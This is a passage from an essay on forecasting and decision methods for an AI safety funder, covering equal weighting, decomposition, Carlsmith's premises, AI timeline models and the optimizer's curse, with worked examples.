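DeMiguel and colleagues show how badly this can go with two assets that are truly identical. Both return 8% a year with the same volatility, and their returns have a correlation of 0.99. The best split is 50:50. But suppose an investor estimates the first asset's return at 9%. The model sets the two holdings in proportion to

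9 − 0.99 × 8 = 1.08 and 8 − 0.99 × 9 = −0.91.

Dividing each by their sum, 0.17, gives 635% and −535%. A one-point error would thus have the investor borrow and sell more than five times her wealth in one asset to buy the other.

More data would help the classic model, but analysts usually use only five or ten years of returns. With figures typical of the US stock market, DeMiguel and colleagues calculate that the model would need more than 250 years (3,000 months) of returns to beat equal division among 25 assets, and more than 500 years (6,000 months) for 50 assets. Optimisers are more likely to beat an equal split when the record is long, the assets are few, and the best portfolio is much better than an equal split.

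Equal division has held up fairly well since. *The equally weighted portfolio still remains a challenging benchmark* (Gelmini and Uberti, 2024) repeated the test with data up to 2023, which included the 2008 financial crisis and the pandemic. More strategies than in the original study beat equal division in at least one data set, but none beat it in all of them.

A foundation dividing $10 million among five areas of AI safety knows far less about its options than these investors did, since nobody publishes monthly returns on safety research. Despite this lack of data, equal division may suit the foundation less well than it suited them. The assets in these studies were mostly broad portfolios, such as whole industries or national stock markets, so even the worst was reasonable to own, whereas a research agenda can be worthless or harmful. How much each kind of work gets also depends on how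 the foundation draws up its list. If it splits policy work into four areas and counts technical research as one, policy gets 80% of the money.

DeMiguel and colleagues proposed equal division as a benchmark that more sophisticated methods should have to beat, not as a recommendation, and a funder can use it the same way. If a model moves most of the budget to one area because of a small difference between two guesses, the staff should treat the result much as they would treat the 635% allocation.

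### What counts as simple?

Green and Armstrong (2015), in *Simple versus complex forecasting*, make the broadest case for simplicity. They found 32 papers containing 97 comparisons of simple and complex methods. In 81 of the comparisons, the simple method was about as accurate as the complex one or more accurate. In the 25 papers that let them measure the difference, complexity raised forecast errors by 27% on average. They repeatedly asked for evidence favoring complexity but found no paper in which complex methods were more accurate on balance.

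Green and Armstrong admit that the 27% figure is rough. They decided for themselves which methods counted as simple, and one paper's researchers disagreed with how they read its results. Of the 97 comparisons, 62 involved extending a series of past figures, such as monthly sales, and only four involved human judgment.

A bigger difficulty is their definition of "simple". They call a forecast simple if its users can understand how it was made, regardless of how many variables it includes or how much work it takes. One of their best examples is a forecast of US presidential elections that took all 27 variables from nine earlier models and weighted them equally. Its errors were 29% smaller than those of the most accurate of the nine. This is good evidence for equal weights, but the "simple" model used more information than any of the nine.

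They also count rule-based forecasting among the simple methods. *Golden Rule of Forecasting* (Armstrong, Green and Graefe, 2015) describes it as having 99 rules, which adjust a forecast for up to 28 features of the data. Few people would call that simple, even if they could follow each rule.

Under this definition, a Fermi estimate is simple too. Green and Armstrong treat breaking a problem into parts as a way of simplifying it, though they warn that errors can compound when the parts are multiplied. They acknowledge that other researchers, including some whom Brighton and Gigerenzer cite, think it adds complexity. Brighton and Gigerenzer describe averaging several forecasts as added complexity that can reduce variance, whereas Green and Armstrong call it simple. So the analyst can't use the 27% to decide whether to add another factor to her chain. Her Fermi estimate is easy to understand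 but may still contain too many guesses.

### Where complex models catch up

The M competitions, a series of public forecasting contests run by the researcher Spyros Makridakis and his colleagues, show how the advantage of simple methods has changed. Contestants forecast the next values in business and economic series, and the organisers compare the forecasts with what happened. The strongest simple methods are usually predicting no change and exponential smoothing, a weighted average of past values in which recent ones count most.

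Simple methods won the first competition, in 1982. Green and Armstrong calculate that, across 1,001 series, the two simplest suitable methods had errors 34% smaller than the average of the more complex ones. A similar comparison for the second competition, published in 1993, gave 27%. By the third, in 2000, the advantage was only about 1%. Green and Armstrong suggest that contestants had learned how hard the simple methods were to beat, so fewer of them entered the complex methods that had failed before.

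An elaborate method won even on data from the first competition. Armstrong and colleagues report that the 99-rule procedure forecast the yearly series more accurately than any other method. Its one-year-ahead errors were 18% smaller than those of an equally weighted average of forecasts, and its six-year-ahead errors were 42% smaller. The rules were based on what forecasters already knew about which method suits which kind of series, so the procedure didn't have to estimate this from each short series.

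The fourth competition, in 2018, used 100,000 series. A hybrid of exponential smoothing and a neural network won, with errors about 10% smaller than those of a plain average of three smoothing methods. Most of the other top entries combined several methods. Entries that relied on machine learning alone did worse than the plain average. In the fifth competition, two years later, contestants forecast daily sales of about 3,000 products in ten Walmart stores. The winner relied on machine learning alone, using large collections of decision trees, and beat the best simple benchmark by more than 20%. Fewer than one team in ten beat that benchmark.

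Neural networks were already decades old when they did badly in the third competition. Later models did better mainly because they had more data to learn from. Earlier methods usually fitted each series separately, so a model with many parameters might have only a few dozen observations to fit them. The later winners trained one model on thousands of related series, so that a rise in sales of one brand of crisps before a holiday helps predict sales of the others. The Walmart contestants also had prices and a calendar of events. This much data reduces the variance of a flexible model's forecasts enough to make the flexibility useful.

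Pretrained forecasting models take this further. Amazon's Chronos-2, released in October 2025, learned from a huge collection of time series and can forecast a new one without any fitting. On public benchmarks, it and its main rivals beat standard statistical methods on average, although such scores can overstate a model's accuracy if its training data overlap with the test data. These models may well help a funder forecast monthly applications, but they can't help as much to predict the date of an AI breakthrough, because there aren't thousands of similar histories to train on.

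### Heuristics as very strong prior beliefs

If complex models overreact to small samples, a forecaster can limit how much they respond to the data instead of throwing information away. Parpart, Jones and Love show in *Heuristics as Bayesian inference under extreme priors* that take the best and equal weights are both extreme cases of this approach. In Bayesian statistics, a forecaster starts with a belief, called a prior, and updates it with data. The stronger the prior, the less the data can change it.

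For equal weights, Parpart and colleagues start from a method called ridge regression. Ordinary regression picks the weights w that make the prediction errors as small as possible. Ridge regression adds a penalty for large weights, and minimises

sum of squared errors + θ × sum of squared weights.

When θ is zero, this is ordinary regression. As θ grows, all the weights shrink towards zero. Parpart and colleagues also assume that the forecaster knows whether each cue raises or lowers the outcome. They prove that the weights become equal in relative size as the prior becomes infinitely strong. Their overall size doesn't affect which of two options is judged better, so for that task the model simply counts the cues for and against. A related model, with a prior that ignores overlap between cues, becomes the take-the-best heuristic.

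Parpart and colleagues then tried priors of many strengths on the 20 data sets that had made the take-the-best heuristic famous. In every one, a prior of intermediate strength predicted better than either extreme. So the heuristics had beaten ordinary regression, which has no prior, but would have lost to a model that used the same data with an intermediate prior. As expected, the result also depended on the amount of data. In predicting which of two houses sold for more, take-the-best won when the methods learned from 20 pairs of houses and lost when they learned from 100.

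In practice, though, somebody has to choose the strength of the prior before seeing the answers. With two dozen grants, a foundation could easily choose badly, whereas equal weights require no choice. A more useful result for such a foundation is that ordinary regression beat equal weights when Parpart and colleagues gave the methods the direction of each cue in advance. Much of the trouble with regression on small samples seems to come from getting the direction of a cue wrong. If programme officers are sure that a finished project is a good sign, they should put that into the model instead of estimating the direction from 20 grants.

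The foundation could start its scorecard with equal weights and move partway towards fitted weights as results come in. If a regression on 40 grants gives "has finished a similar project" three times the weight of the other factors, the staff might double its weight for now and revisit it after 80 grants.

### Two ways to forecast AI progress

AI timelines, forecasts of when AI will reach some level of ability, affect nearly every choice an AI safety funder makes. In early 2025 METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, published a trend that many forecasters now use. METR measures a system's "time horizon", which is how long a skilled person would take to do the tasks that the system can complete at a given success rate. The horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and about every 3.5 months in 2024 and early 2025.

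In April 2025 the AI Futures Project published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI becomes superintelligent within a few years, along with a model to support its timing. The model forecasts when a leading company will have a "superhuman coder", an AI that can do any coding task its best engineer can, but much faster and more cheaply. One version extends METR's trend until the horizon is long enough for a superhuman coder. It also accounts for AI speeding up AI research and runs many simulations with different inputs.

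The modellers started from a 15-minute horizon at an 80% success rate. One estimated that a superhuman coder needs a horizon of 1.5 months of work, while Eli Lifland estimated ten years. The modellers also gave 45% of the weight to a curve in which each doubling of the horizon takes 10% less time than the one before.

The next table shows how long it would take to reach each threshold from April 2025 under simple assumptions. It uses a 2,000-hour working year and leaves out the model's other adjustments.

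| Time per doubling | To 1.5 months of work | To ten years of work |
|---|---|---|
| 7 months | 5.8 years | 9.5 years |
| 4.5 months | 3.7 years | 6.1 years |
| 3.5 months | 2.9 years | 4.8 years |
| 4.5 months at first, then 10% less each time | 2.4 years | 3.1 years |

The dates run from autumn 2027 to late 2034. The top three rows show forecasts that are about as simple as they can be, yet their dates still differ by more than six years because each forecaster has to choose which stretch of the trend to extend and where to stop.

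In June 2025 a physicist who blogs as titotal published a long critique of the model. His main target was the accelerating curve. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months and each one after it takes 10% less, the time needed for infinitely many doublings is

4.5 × (1 + 0.9 + 0.9² + …) = 4.5 ÷ 0.1 = 45 months.

So the horizon becomes infinite in under four years, however short or long it is at the start. When another reader changed the starting horizon from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds, the most likely arrival date in the simulation was still 2026, although the median moved to 2035.

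The 10% was a guess, and the simulations never varied it, so their spread of dates didn't include any uncertainty about it. If each doubling took 5% less time, the curve would reach infinity after 90 months; if each took 15% less, it would do so after 30. In Parpart's terms, the modellers had put an infinitely strong prior on one of their most important numbers.

The AI Futures Project's *Response to titotal’s critique of our AI 2027 timelines model* acknowledges some mistakes. Fixing a bug that titotal had found moved the median date for a superhuman coder back by nine months. After the modellers dealt with all the problems that he and another critic had raised, the median with Lifland's inputs moved from August 2027 to November 2029, and the chance of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 fell from about 55% to about 30%. Almost all of that change came from correcting the model rather than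 from news about AI.

They stood by the accelerating curve and said they should have given it more than 45%. METR defines task length by how long people take. An AI that was better than people at tasks of every length would therefore have an infinite horizon, and a steady doubling never reaches infinity. This is a good reason to expect the curve to bend upwards at some point. It doesn't show that the bend had already begun in 2025, or that each doubling should take 10% less time. The dates in the bottom row of the table depend on both assumptions.

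After two years, the seven-month trend gives a horizon of about 3 hours, the steady 3.5-month trend gives 29, and the accelerating curve gives 38. New measurements will make it easy to tell the seven-month trend from the other two. But METR's measurements are noisy, so the gap between 29 and 38 hours would be hard to detect, even though those two curves reach the ten-year threshold 20 months apart.

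The AI Futures Project defends its model by comparing it with having no model. Decisions such as whether to go to law school depend on AI timelines even if nobody writes the timelines down, and the project argues that "vibes+modeling is better than just vibes alone". That seems right, but a plain extension of METR's trend is also a model, and the elaborate one has to do better than that. It can include important factors that a straight trend leaves out, such as AI speeding up AI research, but its mistakes are harder to see. Anyone can check a line on a chart, while checking the code took a physicist a good deal of spare time. *The practical value of flawed models*, a reply that largely takes the modellers' side, points out that another version of the model fitted a curve to benchmark scores and then never used it in the simulation.

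When forecasting the next year or so, a funder should probably start from the recent trend and depart from it only for a specific reason. For longer forecasts, the shape of the curve matters most, and neither method has enough data to determine it. The elaborate model is then most useful for finding which assumptions change the predicted date.

The foundation can also check whether the date affects its choice. If the standards group has only a 5% chance of success, the training programme leads by 21 points to 19.5. Suppose the programme's benefit is spread evenly over the ten years after the grant, while the standard keeps its value no matter when AI arrives. If AI replaces human safety researchers one year before the ten years are up, the programme loses 2.1 points and falls behind. The foundation can therefore see that the programme's lead is too small to rely on without knowing whether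 the right date is 2028 or 2034.

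## Does breaking a question into parts improve the guess?

Hardly anyone can guess how much a $10 million grant would reduce the risk of an AI catastrophe. The earlier grant estimate replaced that question with three that seemed easier: how large the risk is, how much of it a doubling of the field would remove, and what fraction of that doubling the grant would pay for. Every Fermi estimate depends on this step, which psychologists call decomposition and have tested on questions with known answers.

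In *Judgmental Decomposition*, MacGregor and Armstrong (1994) studied breaking a question into parts that people estimate and then multiply together. For this to work, they argued, the whole has to be hard to guess, the parts have to be easier to guess than the whole, and errors in the parts shouldn't be positively correlated.

They expected decomposition to help most with very large numbers that people don't already know, because most of us have little feel for them. An earlier paper that Armstrong co-wrote reported that a Philadelphia radio station had received 66.5 billion cards bearing the words "Carefree Sugarless Gum", when the true figure was 66.5 million. Other papers repeated the misprint, and nobody questioned it.

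### Presidents, car accidents and bushels of wheat

MacGregor and Armstrong first reanalysed two older studies. They measured error as a ratio, so a guess of half or double the true figure is off by a factor of 2. Six problems in one study were extreme, meaning that the answers were large and people's guesses differed widely. One asked how many cigarettes Americans consume. Decomposition cut the typical error on these problems from a factor of 99 to a factor of 3. On five problems that were more familiar, such as the number of physicians, it raised the typical error from 1.8 to 2.3. In the other study, it reduced the error from 18 to 5.7 on three extreme problems and from 5.4 to 2.3 on the one non-extreme problem.

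A single analyst shouldn't expect to get within a factor of 3 of the truth. For the first study, MacGregor and Armstrong averaged everybody's guesses before comparing them with the truth, which lets individual errors cancel. They also classified problems as extreme or familiar after collecting the data, and five of that study's 16 problems fell into neither group.

Their own experiment is better evidence. They recruited 280 people through a newspaper at the University of Oregon and collected 1,078 estimates on ten problems. They randomly assigned people either to guess the answer directly or to estimate parts that the researchers chose. The table shows the typical error factor for each method.

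| Question | True answer | Direct guess | Guess in parts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Circumference of a 50-cent coin, in inches | 3.71 | 1.8 | 1.4 |
| Number of US presidents | 41 | 1.2 | 1.4 |
| Argentine immigrants to the US in a year | 2,800 | 4.9 | 47 |
| US bank failures in a year | 4,004 | 10 | 20 |
| Area of the US, in square miles | 3.5 million | 34 | 1.7 |
| Circulation of *TV Guide* | 16.9 million | 7.8 | 11 |
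| Pairs of athletic shoes made in a year | 23.4 million | 20 | 16 |
| Car accidents in a year | 24.1 million | 93 | 1.9 |
| Pairs of men's trousers made in a year | 124 million | 17 | 10 |
| Bushels of wheat grown worldwide in a year | 4.2 billion | 46 | 6.9 |

Decomposition improved estimates of five of the six large numbers and worsened them for three of the four small ones. MacGregor and Armstrong describe the gain on the large numbers as roughly 20-fold, but they got that figure by subtracting one error factor from the other. Dividing them instead gives a median gain of about a factor of 4. The gains for shoes and trousers were small enough to be due to chance.

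Decomposition went wrong on the question about Argentine immigrants because the parts were no easier to estimate than the answer itself. Guesses at each part varied as much as direct guesses at the answer, and people typically missed one part, the US population, by a factor of about 2. The wheat question met all three conditions. The middle half of direct guesses covered a range of about 2,000 to one, and decomposition narrowed it to about eight to one.

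MacGregor and Armstrong suggest a check based on this spread. A small group guesses the answer both directly and by decomposition, and if the direct guesses agree more closely, the forecaster should use those. A foundation could run this check with a few staff in an afternoon. But people can agree and still be wrong. On car accidents, a forecaster using this check would have chosen the direct guesses, which agreed more closely but were off by a factor of 93, compared with 1.9 for the decomposed ones.

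Even when decomposition helps, the estimates are rough. People who broke questions into parts expected 33% of their answers to fall within 10% of the truth, but 9% did. People who guessed directly expected 39% and got 11%, so they were slightly more overconfident.

None of the ten questions had a small probability as its answer. MacGregor and Armstrong expected people to guess too high when the true figure is around one in 10 million, but didn't test this. If decomposition works for small probabilities as it does for large quantities, it could help estimate the effect of the $10 million grant, which came out at 0.01 percentage points. It looks less promising for the analyst's 10% chance that a regulator adopts the testing standard. Because 10% isn't extreme, splitting the estimate into five steps might make it worse.

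The grant estimate meets the second condition less well. An analyst can work out the grant's share of a doubling from salaries and headcounts, which is easier than guessing the whole. The share of risk that a doubling removes is harder to estimate. The participants in Oregon knew roughly how many people live in the United States, but nobody has comparable knowledge of what safety research achieves.

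### How errors multiply

If an analyst overestimates two inputs by 20% each and multiplies them, the result is 44% too high. The inputs to AI risk estimates are much rougher than that.

Suppose each of the grant's three inputs could be off by a factor of 5 in either direction. If all three errors go the same way, the product is off by 5 × 5 × 5 = 125. Independent errors partly cancel. To see how much, we can use logarithms, which turn multiplication into addition. Each input then has an error of the same size, and three independent errors of equal size combine to √3, or about 1.73, times one of them. So the product may be off by

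5^√3 ≈ 16.

The next table applies this to the grant, which looked 400 times as cost-effective as the benchmark of $5,000 per life saved.

| Errors in the three inputs | Product may be off by | Times better than the benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 16 | 25 to 6,500 |
| Correlation of 0.5 between each pair | 52 | 8 to 21,000 |
| Fully correlated | 125 | 3 to 50,000 |

An analyst who is enthusiastic about AI safety may well guess high on all three inputs, which would push her estimate towards the bottom row. But some errors offset each other. If the risk is higher than she thinks because the technical problem is very hard, doubling the field probably removes a smaller share of that risk.

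MacGregor's later chapter, *Decomposition for Judgmental Forecasting and Estimation*, recommends breaking up the same question in more than one way and combining the answers. For the grant, a second breakdown might start with how many researchers similar grants have trained and what those researchers went on to do. This helps only if the two breakdowns don't share their least reliable input. If both need a guess at how much risk a researcher removes, both answers will be wrong when that guess is wrong.

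Rough inputs also separate the average outcome from the middle one. Suppose each input is equally likely to be a fifth of the analyst's guess, exactly her guess, or five times her guess. The median result for the grant is then the 400 she calculated. But each input averages

(0.2 + 1 + 5) ÷ 3 ≈ 2.07 times her guess,

so with independent errors the product averages 2.07³, or about 8.8 times her answer. That makes the grant about 3,500 times better than the benchmark. The average is higher because an input that is five times her guess adds far more than one that is a fifth of it takes away.

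Expected value is an average, so on her own assumptions the analyst should report 3,500. But more than half of that figure comes from the one case in 27 where all three inputs are five times her guess. In that case, $10 million would remove 1.25 percentage points of the risk of extinction, which a funder should find very hard to believe. Stating more uncertainty would raise her expected value and make it depend more on results like that one. This is one reason to use shrinkage, which moves a rough estimate towards a prior expectation.

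### Carlsmith's six premises

The grant estimate takes the risk of catastrophe as a single input, but that risk can itself be calculated by multiplying a chain of probabilities. The best-known example is Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), written while he worked at Open Philanthropy. He asks how likely it is that, by 2070, AI systems that seek power in ways nobody intended will cause an existential catastrophe, an event that drastically reduces the value of humanity's future. He breaks this question into six premises and gives each a probability, assuming the earlier ones are true.

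Superforecasters working for the forecasting company Good Judgment later estimated the same six probabilities. Carlsmith reports their figures in *Superforecasting the premises in “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* (2023).

| Premise | Carlsmith | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| People can afford to build AI that makes plans, understands power and beats the best humans at important tasks | 65% | 80% |
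| There are strong incentives to build it | 80% | 90% |
| Building versions that won't seek power in unintended ways is much harder than building ones that will but still look attractive to use | 40% | 58% |
| Some systems in use seek power and cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 25% |
| They permanently disempower nearly all of humanity | 40% | 5% |
| This is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 40% |
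| Product | 5% | 0.2% |

Carlsmith told readers to hold his numbers "very lightly". When he tried low and high probabilities for the premises, the product ranged from about 1% to about 40%, and his central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending on his mood. In May 2022, about a year after first releasing the report, he added a note putting his overall estimate above 10%. He doesn't say in the note which premises he had changed his mind about.

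AI companies are now trying hard to build systems of roughly this kind, so the first two premises look much more likely than they did in 2021. If we set both to 100% and keep Carlsmith's other probabilities the same, the product rises from 5% to 10%.

### Do more steps make the answer too low?

Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first people to write about AI risk, thinks that estimating a probability by multiplying the chances of successive stages tends to mislead. His example in *The Multiple Stage Fallacy* is a forecast that the statistician Nate Silver made in August 2015. Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump had to get through to win the Republican presidential nomination and gave each a 50% chance, which comes to about 2% overall. After Trump had passed four, Silver's estimates implied a 25% chance of passing the last two, while the probability on prediction markets was 74%.

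According to Yudkowsky, people make three mistakes when they break an outcome into stages and multiply the probabilities. They don't fully imagine what the world would be like if the earlier stages had happened. They forget that there may be other routes to the same outcome. And they avoid probabilities near 0% or 100%, so each stage they add lowers the product.

An invented example shows how large the first mistake can be. Suppose a candidate is equally likely to be strong or weak. A strong one has a 90% chance at each of six stages, and a weak one has 10%. Before the race starts, every stage looks like a 50% chance, and multiplying six of those gives 1.6%. But a candidate who wins the first stage is probably strong, so the second is an 82% chance, the third is 89%, and the rest are about 90%. The true chance of winning all six is

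0.5 × 0.9⁶ + 0.5 × 0.1⁶ ≈ 27%.

The forecaster who multiplied the 50s would get an estimate that is too low by a factor of 17, even though she was right about each stage on its own.

Yudkowsky's worst example was a blog post by Jeff Kaufman estimating the chance that cryonics works, meaning that future doctors revive people frozen after death. Kaufman's reply, *Multiple Stage Fallacy?*, points out that he had made every probability conditional on the earlier steps. He accepts that it's hard to imagine being surprised several times in a row, but he still thinks breaking a question into steps is a good method. Businesses routinely use it to predict how many people will get through each step towards a purchase, and he says it works much better there than guessing the final rate.

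A shop, however, can measure how many of the people who put something in their basket go on to pay. Those people have already passed the earlier steps, so the shop observes the conditional probability that a forecaster has to imagine. Neither Kaufman nor Carlsmith could do that. Still, one failed forecast and one disputed blog post don't show that the method usually fails, and Kaufman was right to ask for more examples.

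Carlsmith listed these problems in his report and said that his product was a lower bound, since AI could cause a catastrophe without all six premises being true. He would have added a percentage point or two for such cases. He also tried a version with three premises, at 65%, 35% and 20%, and again got about 5%. As he says, this is a weak check, because by then he was used to thinking in terms of the six.

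In *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, Soares, who reviewed the report, gave the three premises probabilities of 85%, 95% and 95%. He thought the resulting 77% was probably still too low, partly because of the same bias. Yudkowsky returned to the subject in December 2025 in *Contradict my take on OpenPhil’s past AI beliefs*, where he called the 5% the result of a "blatant Multiple Stage Fallacy" and argued that beliefs of this kind had controlled funding.

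The format can't explain most of the gap between Carlsmith's 5% and Soares's 77%, because Soares used the same three premises as Carlsmith's short version. They disagreed about the probability of each premise, especially the last two. Soares gave both 95%, while Carlsmith gave them 35% and 20%. A funder who wants to know who is right has to look at their reasons for those numbers.

In *Eli's review of “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, Lifland objects to Carlsmith's choice of which outcome to break into parts. Carlsmith lists what has to happen for a catastrophe, while Lifland would list what has to happen for humanity to reach a state in which catastrophe is very unlikely. This choice can matter more than any of the inputs. Someone who gives 60% to each of six steps towards catastrophe gets a risk of about 5%. If she instead lists six things that all have to go right and gives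 each of those 60%, she gets about a 5% chance of safety and a 95% risk. She could calculate the risk both ways before trusting either result, because a gap that large would show that her answer depended mostly on the format.

### Do missing steps make it too high?

A short chain can err in the other direction. Carlsmith warns that an argument with very few premises, or a direct guess, may hide how many things have to happen. For the testing standard, the analyst multiplied a 10% chance of adoption by 200 points, with no separate step for whether AI companies would comply. Suppose there is a 50% chance that they would, and that a standard they ignore is worth the same 10 points as an unadopted draft. The standard's expected value then drops from 29 points to 19.5, below the training programme's 21, so adding one step reverses the ranking. But if she had already allowed for non-compliance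 when she chose 200, the extra step would count the same doubt twice. She can avoid this by writing down what each number assumes.

*Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple-stage fallacy* argues that listing many routes to an outcome can also push an estimate up. Suppose someone thinks of ten independent ways for AI to cause a catastrophe and gives each a 10% chance, because anything lower feels overconfident. The chance that at least one happens is then 65%. If the right figure for each is 2%, that chance is 18%.

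Some evidence on how much the format changes people's answers comes from the superforecasters, who put the overall probability of Carlsmith's scenario at 1%, five times the 0.2% that comes from multiplying their median answers to the separate questions. The gap is consistent with the bias Yudkowsky describes, but multiplying medians can produce such a gap even when no forecaster has made a mistake. Suppose three forecasters answer two questions. One says 90% and 10%, another says 10% and 90%, and the third says 20% and 20%. The median for each question is 20%, so multiplying the medians gives 4%. The forecasters' own products are 9%, 9% and 4%, with a median of 9%.

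*'Dissolving' AI Risk* (2022), an essay contest entry by a health economist who writes as Froolow, found a smaller gap. Froolow asked 42 people from online communities interested in AI risk about a chain of steps much like Carlsmith's. The questions assumed that someone builds human-level AI, with no 2070 deadline. Respondents' direct estimates of the risk that out-of-control AI causes a catastrophe averaged 23.2%, while the averages for the separate steps multiplied to 18.7%. Among the 14 who considered themselves at least marginally expert, the figures were 39.1% and 29.6%.

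Going step by step lowered the answer by about a fifth to a quarter, which is much less than the differences between people. MacGregor and Armstrong could look up the area of the United States, but nobody can look up the right answer here, so we don't know which of the two answers is closer to the truth.

### From 18.7% to 1.6%

Froolow then used the survey to argue for a much lower figure. The method came from a 2018 paper by Sandberg, Drexler and Ord on why we see no alien civilisations. A computer picks one respondent's answer at random for each step in the chain, multiplies the picks together, and repeats this 5,000 times. The headline result was a risk of 1.6%, and about half of the simulated results were below 3%.

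Froolow explains that high and low estimates don't cancel out in a chain of probabilities. If four steps are estimated at 60%, one at 10% and one at 100%, the product is 1.3%. The 10% cuts the product to a tenth, and even the 100% can't raise it again, because multiplying by a probability never increases the product.

The 1.6% also depends on how Froolow averaged the 5,000 results. Their ordinary average, or arithmetic mean, is about 10%. The 1.6% is a geometric mean of odds, where odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. Taking a geometric mean involves multiplying the values instead of adding them, which gives very low results much more influence.

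Suppose the risk is equally likely to be 1% or 50%. The arithmetic mean is 25.5%. The odds are 1/99 and 1, so their geometric mean is √(1/99), or about 0.10, which is a probability of about 9%. In 200 worlds, half of each kind, we would expect one catastrophe among the 100 safer worlds and 50 among the others. The total is 51 in 200, or 25.5%, the same as the arithmetic mean.

Readers made this objection soon after the essay appeared, and it seems right. If the simulated results are worlds we might live in, as Froolow describes them, then the overall risk is their arithmetic mean. The geometric mean of odds is easier to defend for combining several people's forecasts of the same event, although forecasters disagree about that too. In the discussion, Froolow expressed only a weak preference for the geometric mean and said the spread of results mattered more than any average.

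The random picking is also a problem because it ignores correlations between one person's answers. Suppose an optimist gives 10% to each of two steps and a pessimist gives 90% to each. Multiplying each person's answers gives 1% and 81%, which average 41%. Mixing their answers adds two results of 9%, which lowers the average to 25%. Froolow acknowledges that the method is "incredibly brittle" when inputs are correlated. The answers in this survey probably were correlated, since someone who expects AI to be hard to align may also expect it to be hard to contain.

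The choice of average matters less to a funder than one might expect from the argument. With a risk of 1.6% instead of 10%, the $10 million grant would still look 64 times better than the benchmark. If the foundation is choosing between two grants that would each remove a fixed share of the same risk, the lower figure reduces both estimates by the same proportion, so their ranking doesn't change.

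The spread matters more when a funder can find out whether the risk is high or low. Froolow compares acting on the average to a clothes shop learning that people have 1.97 legs on average and ordering trousers to match. A foundation might move most of its money to other causes if it knew the risk was 1%, but support much more drastic measures if it knew the risk was 50%. Research that could distinguish these cases may therefore be worth paying for, even if it leaves today's average at 25.5%.

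## How much should an uncertain estimate change a decision?

A foundation that compares several grants will usually make the one with the highest estimated value. That grant will tend to be worth less than estimated, even if the analyst guesses too low as often as too high, because grants she overestimates are more likely to rank first. Smith and Winkler (2006) named this effect the optimizer's curse.

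Suppose ten grants are equally good, and the estimate for each has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 1 point. On average, the highest of the ten estimates will be 1.54 points too high. With four grants the excess is 1.03 points, and with three it is 0.85. So a foundation can make its best option look better just by evaluating more options.

Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer’s Curse*, gives a short proof that the winner's average excess can't be negative. The chosen grant's estimate is at least as high as the estimate for the grant that is truly best, and its true value is at most as high. Therefore

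estimate of chosen − value of chosen ≥ estimate of best − value of best.

If the estimates are unbiased, the right-hand side averages zero, so the left-hand side averages zero or more.

The curse is worst when the options are equally good, because then only the errors separate their estimates. The next table covers three grants whose true values are evenly spaced, using Smith and Winkler's (2007) corrected figures. Their original paper understated the curse, giving an excess of only 0.22 for a gap of 1.

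| Gap between true values | Chance of picking the best | Average excess of the winner |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 33% | 0.85 |
| 1 | 73% | 0.54 |
| 2 | 92% | 0.21 |
| 3 | 98% | 0.07 |

Correlated errors also weaken the curse. Suppose two grants are equally good, and each estimate is equally likely to be too high or too low by the same amount. The foundation has a 75% chance of picking a grant whose estimate is too high if the errors are independent, but only a 50% chance if they always go the same way. Two AI safety grants often share an input such as the risk of catastrophe, and overestimating that input raises both estimates without changing which grant looks better.

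The statistician Andrew Gelman points out in *The optimizer's curse* (2026) that the curse is expecting too much from the chosen option, though the choice itself may be fine. If every estimate is equally noisy, the option with the highest estimate is still the best choice. But a foundation often compares a well-studied option with a speculative one, and then the curse can lead it to choose the wrong one.

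The blogger titotal, in *The best cause will disappoint you*, simulated a choice among 30 charities. Their true effects varied around zero with a standard deviation of 100 lives per $1 million. The errors in the estimates had a standard deviation of 50 lives for the half labeled "grounded" and 200 for the half labeled "speculative". Over ten thousand runs, a speculative charity had the highest estimate 93% of the time, and it was usually the wrong choice. A donor who ignored the speculative charities and picked the grounded one with the highest estimate saved nearly twice as many lives.

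This result depends on titotal's assumption that the speculative charities' true effects are no more spread out than the grounded ones'. If the speculative charities' true effects were also four times as spread out, a speculative estimate would deserve as much trust as a grounded one. People who favour speculative work on AI risk often believe something like this, since they expect a few projects to matter enormously and most to achieve nothing.

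### Averaging the estimate with a prior

GiveWell's *Why we can't take expected value estimates literally (even when they're unbiased)* (2011), by co-founder Holden Karnofsky, argues for correcting uncertain expected-value estimates. Its simplest example is a choice between a restaurant with three reviews averaging 5 stars and one with 200 reviews averaging 4.75. Most people would choose the second. At the time, the website BeerAdvocate handled this problem by adding ten imaginary reviews, each with the site's average score of 3.66, to every beer's real ones. By that method, the restaurant with three reviews would score 3.97 and the other 4.70.

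The general version starts with a prior, which describes how good options of this kind usually are. Let the prior have mean m and standard deviation s. The analyst's estimate is x, and her error has standard deviation e. If both distributions are normal, the most likely true value v is the one that minimises

(v − m)²/s² + (v − x)²/e².

Each term measures how far v is from one of the two sources of information, relative to how reliable that source is. Setting the derivative to zero gives

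v = (m/s² + x/e²) ÷ (1/s² + 1/e²).

The adjusted value is an average of the prior and the estimate, each weighted by the inverse of its variance. If the prior has variance s² and the estimate has variance e², the analyst starts at the prior and moves a fraction s²/(s² + e²) of the way towards her estimate. Dario Amodei worked out the mathematics for GiveWell.

This adjustment can change which of its two applicants the foundation chooses. The analyst estimated 29 points for the testing standard and 21 for the training programme. Suppose grants of this size produce 15 points on average, with a standard deviation of 5. Suppose also that her estimate for the testing standard has an error of 15 points, because it rests on a guess about a regulator, and that her estimate for the training programme has an error of 5. The adjusted estimate for the testing standard is then a tenth of the way from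 15 to 29, or 16.4. The adjusted estimate for the training programme is halfway from 15 to 21, or 18, so the training programme now leads.

The standard would stay ahead if its estimate were off by less than about 9.6 points. The programme officers and the analyst could argue about that number more usefully than about whether to trust models.

### The $10 million grant after shrinkage

The worked example estimated that a $10 million grant would be 400 times as cost-effective as the benchmark of $5,000 per life saved. Because the errors in this estimate multiply, it makes sense to apply the formula to logarithms. On a base-10 log scale, where one unit is a factor of 10, the benchmark is 0 and the estimate is 2.602.

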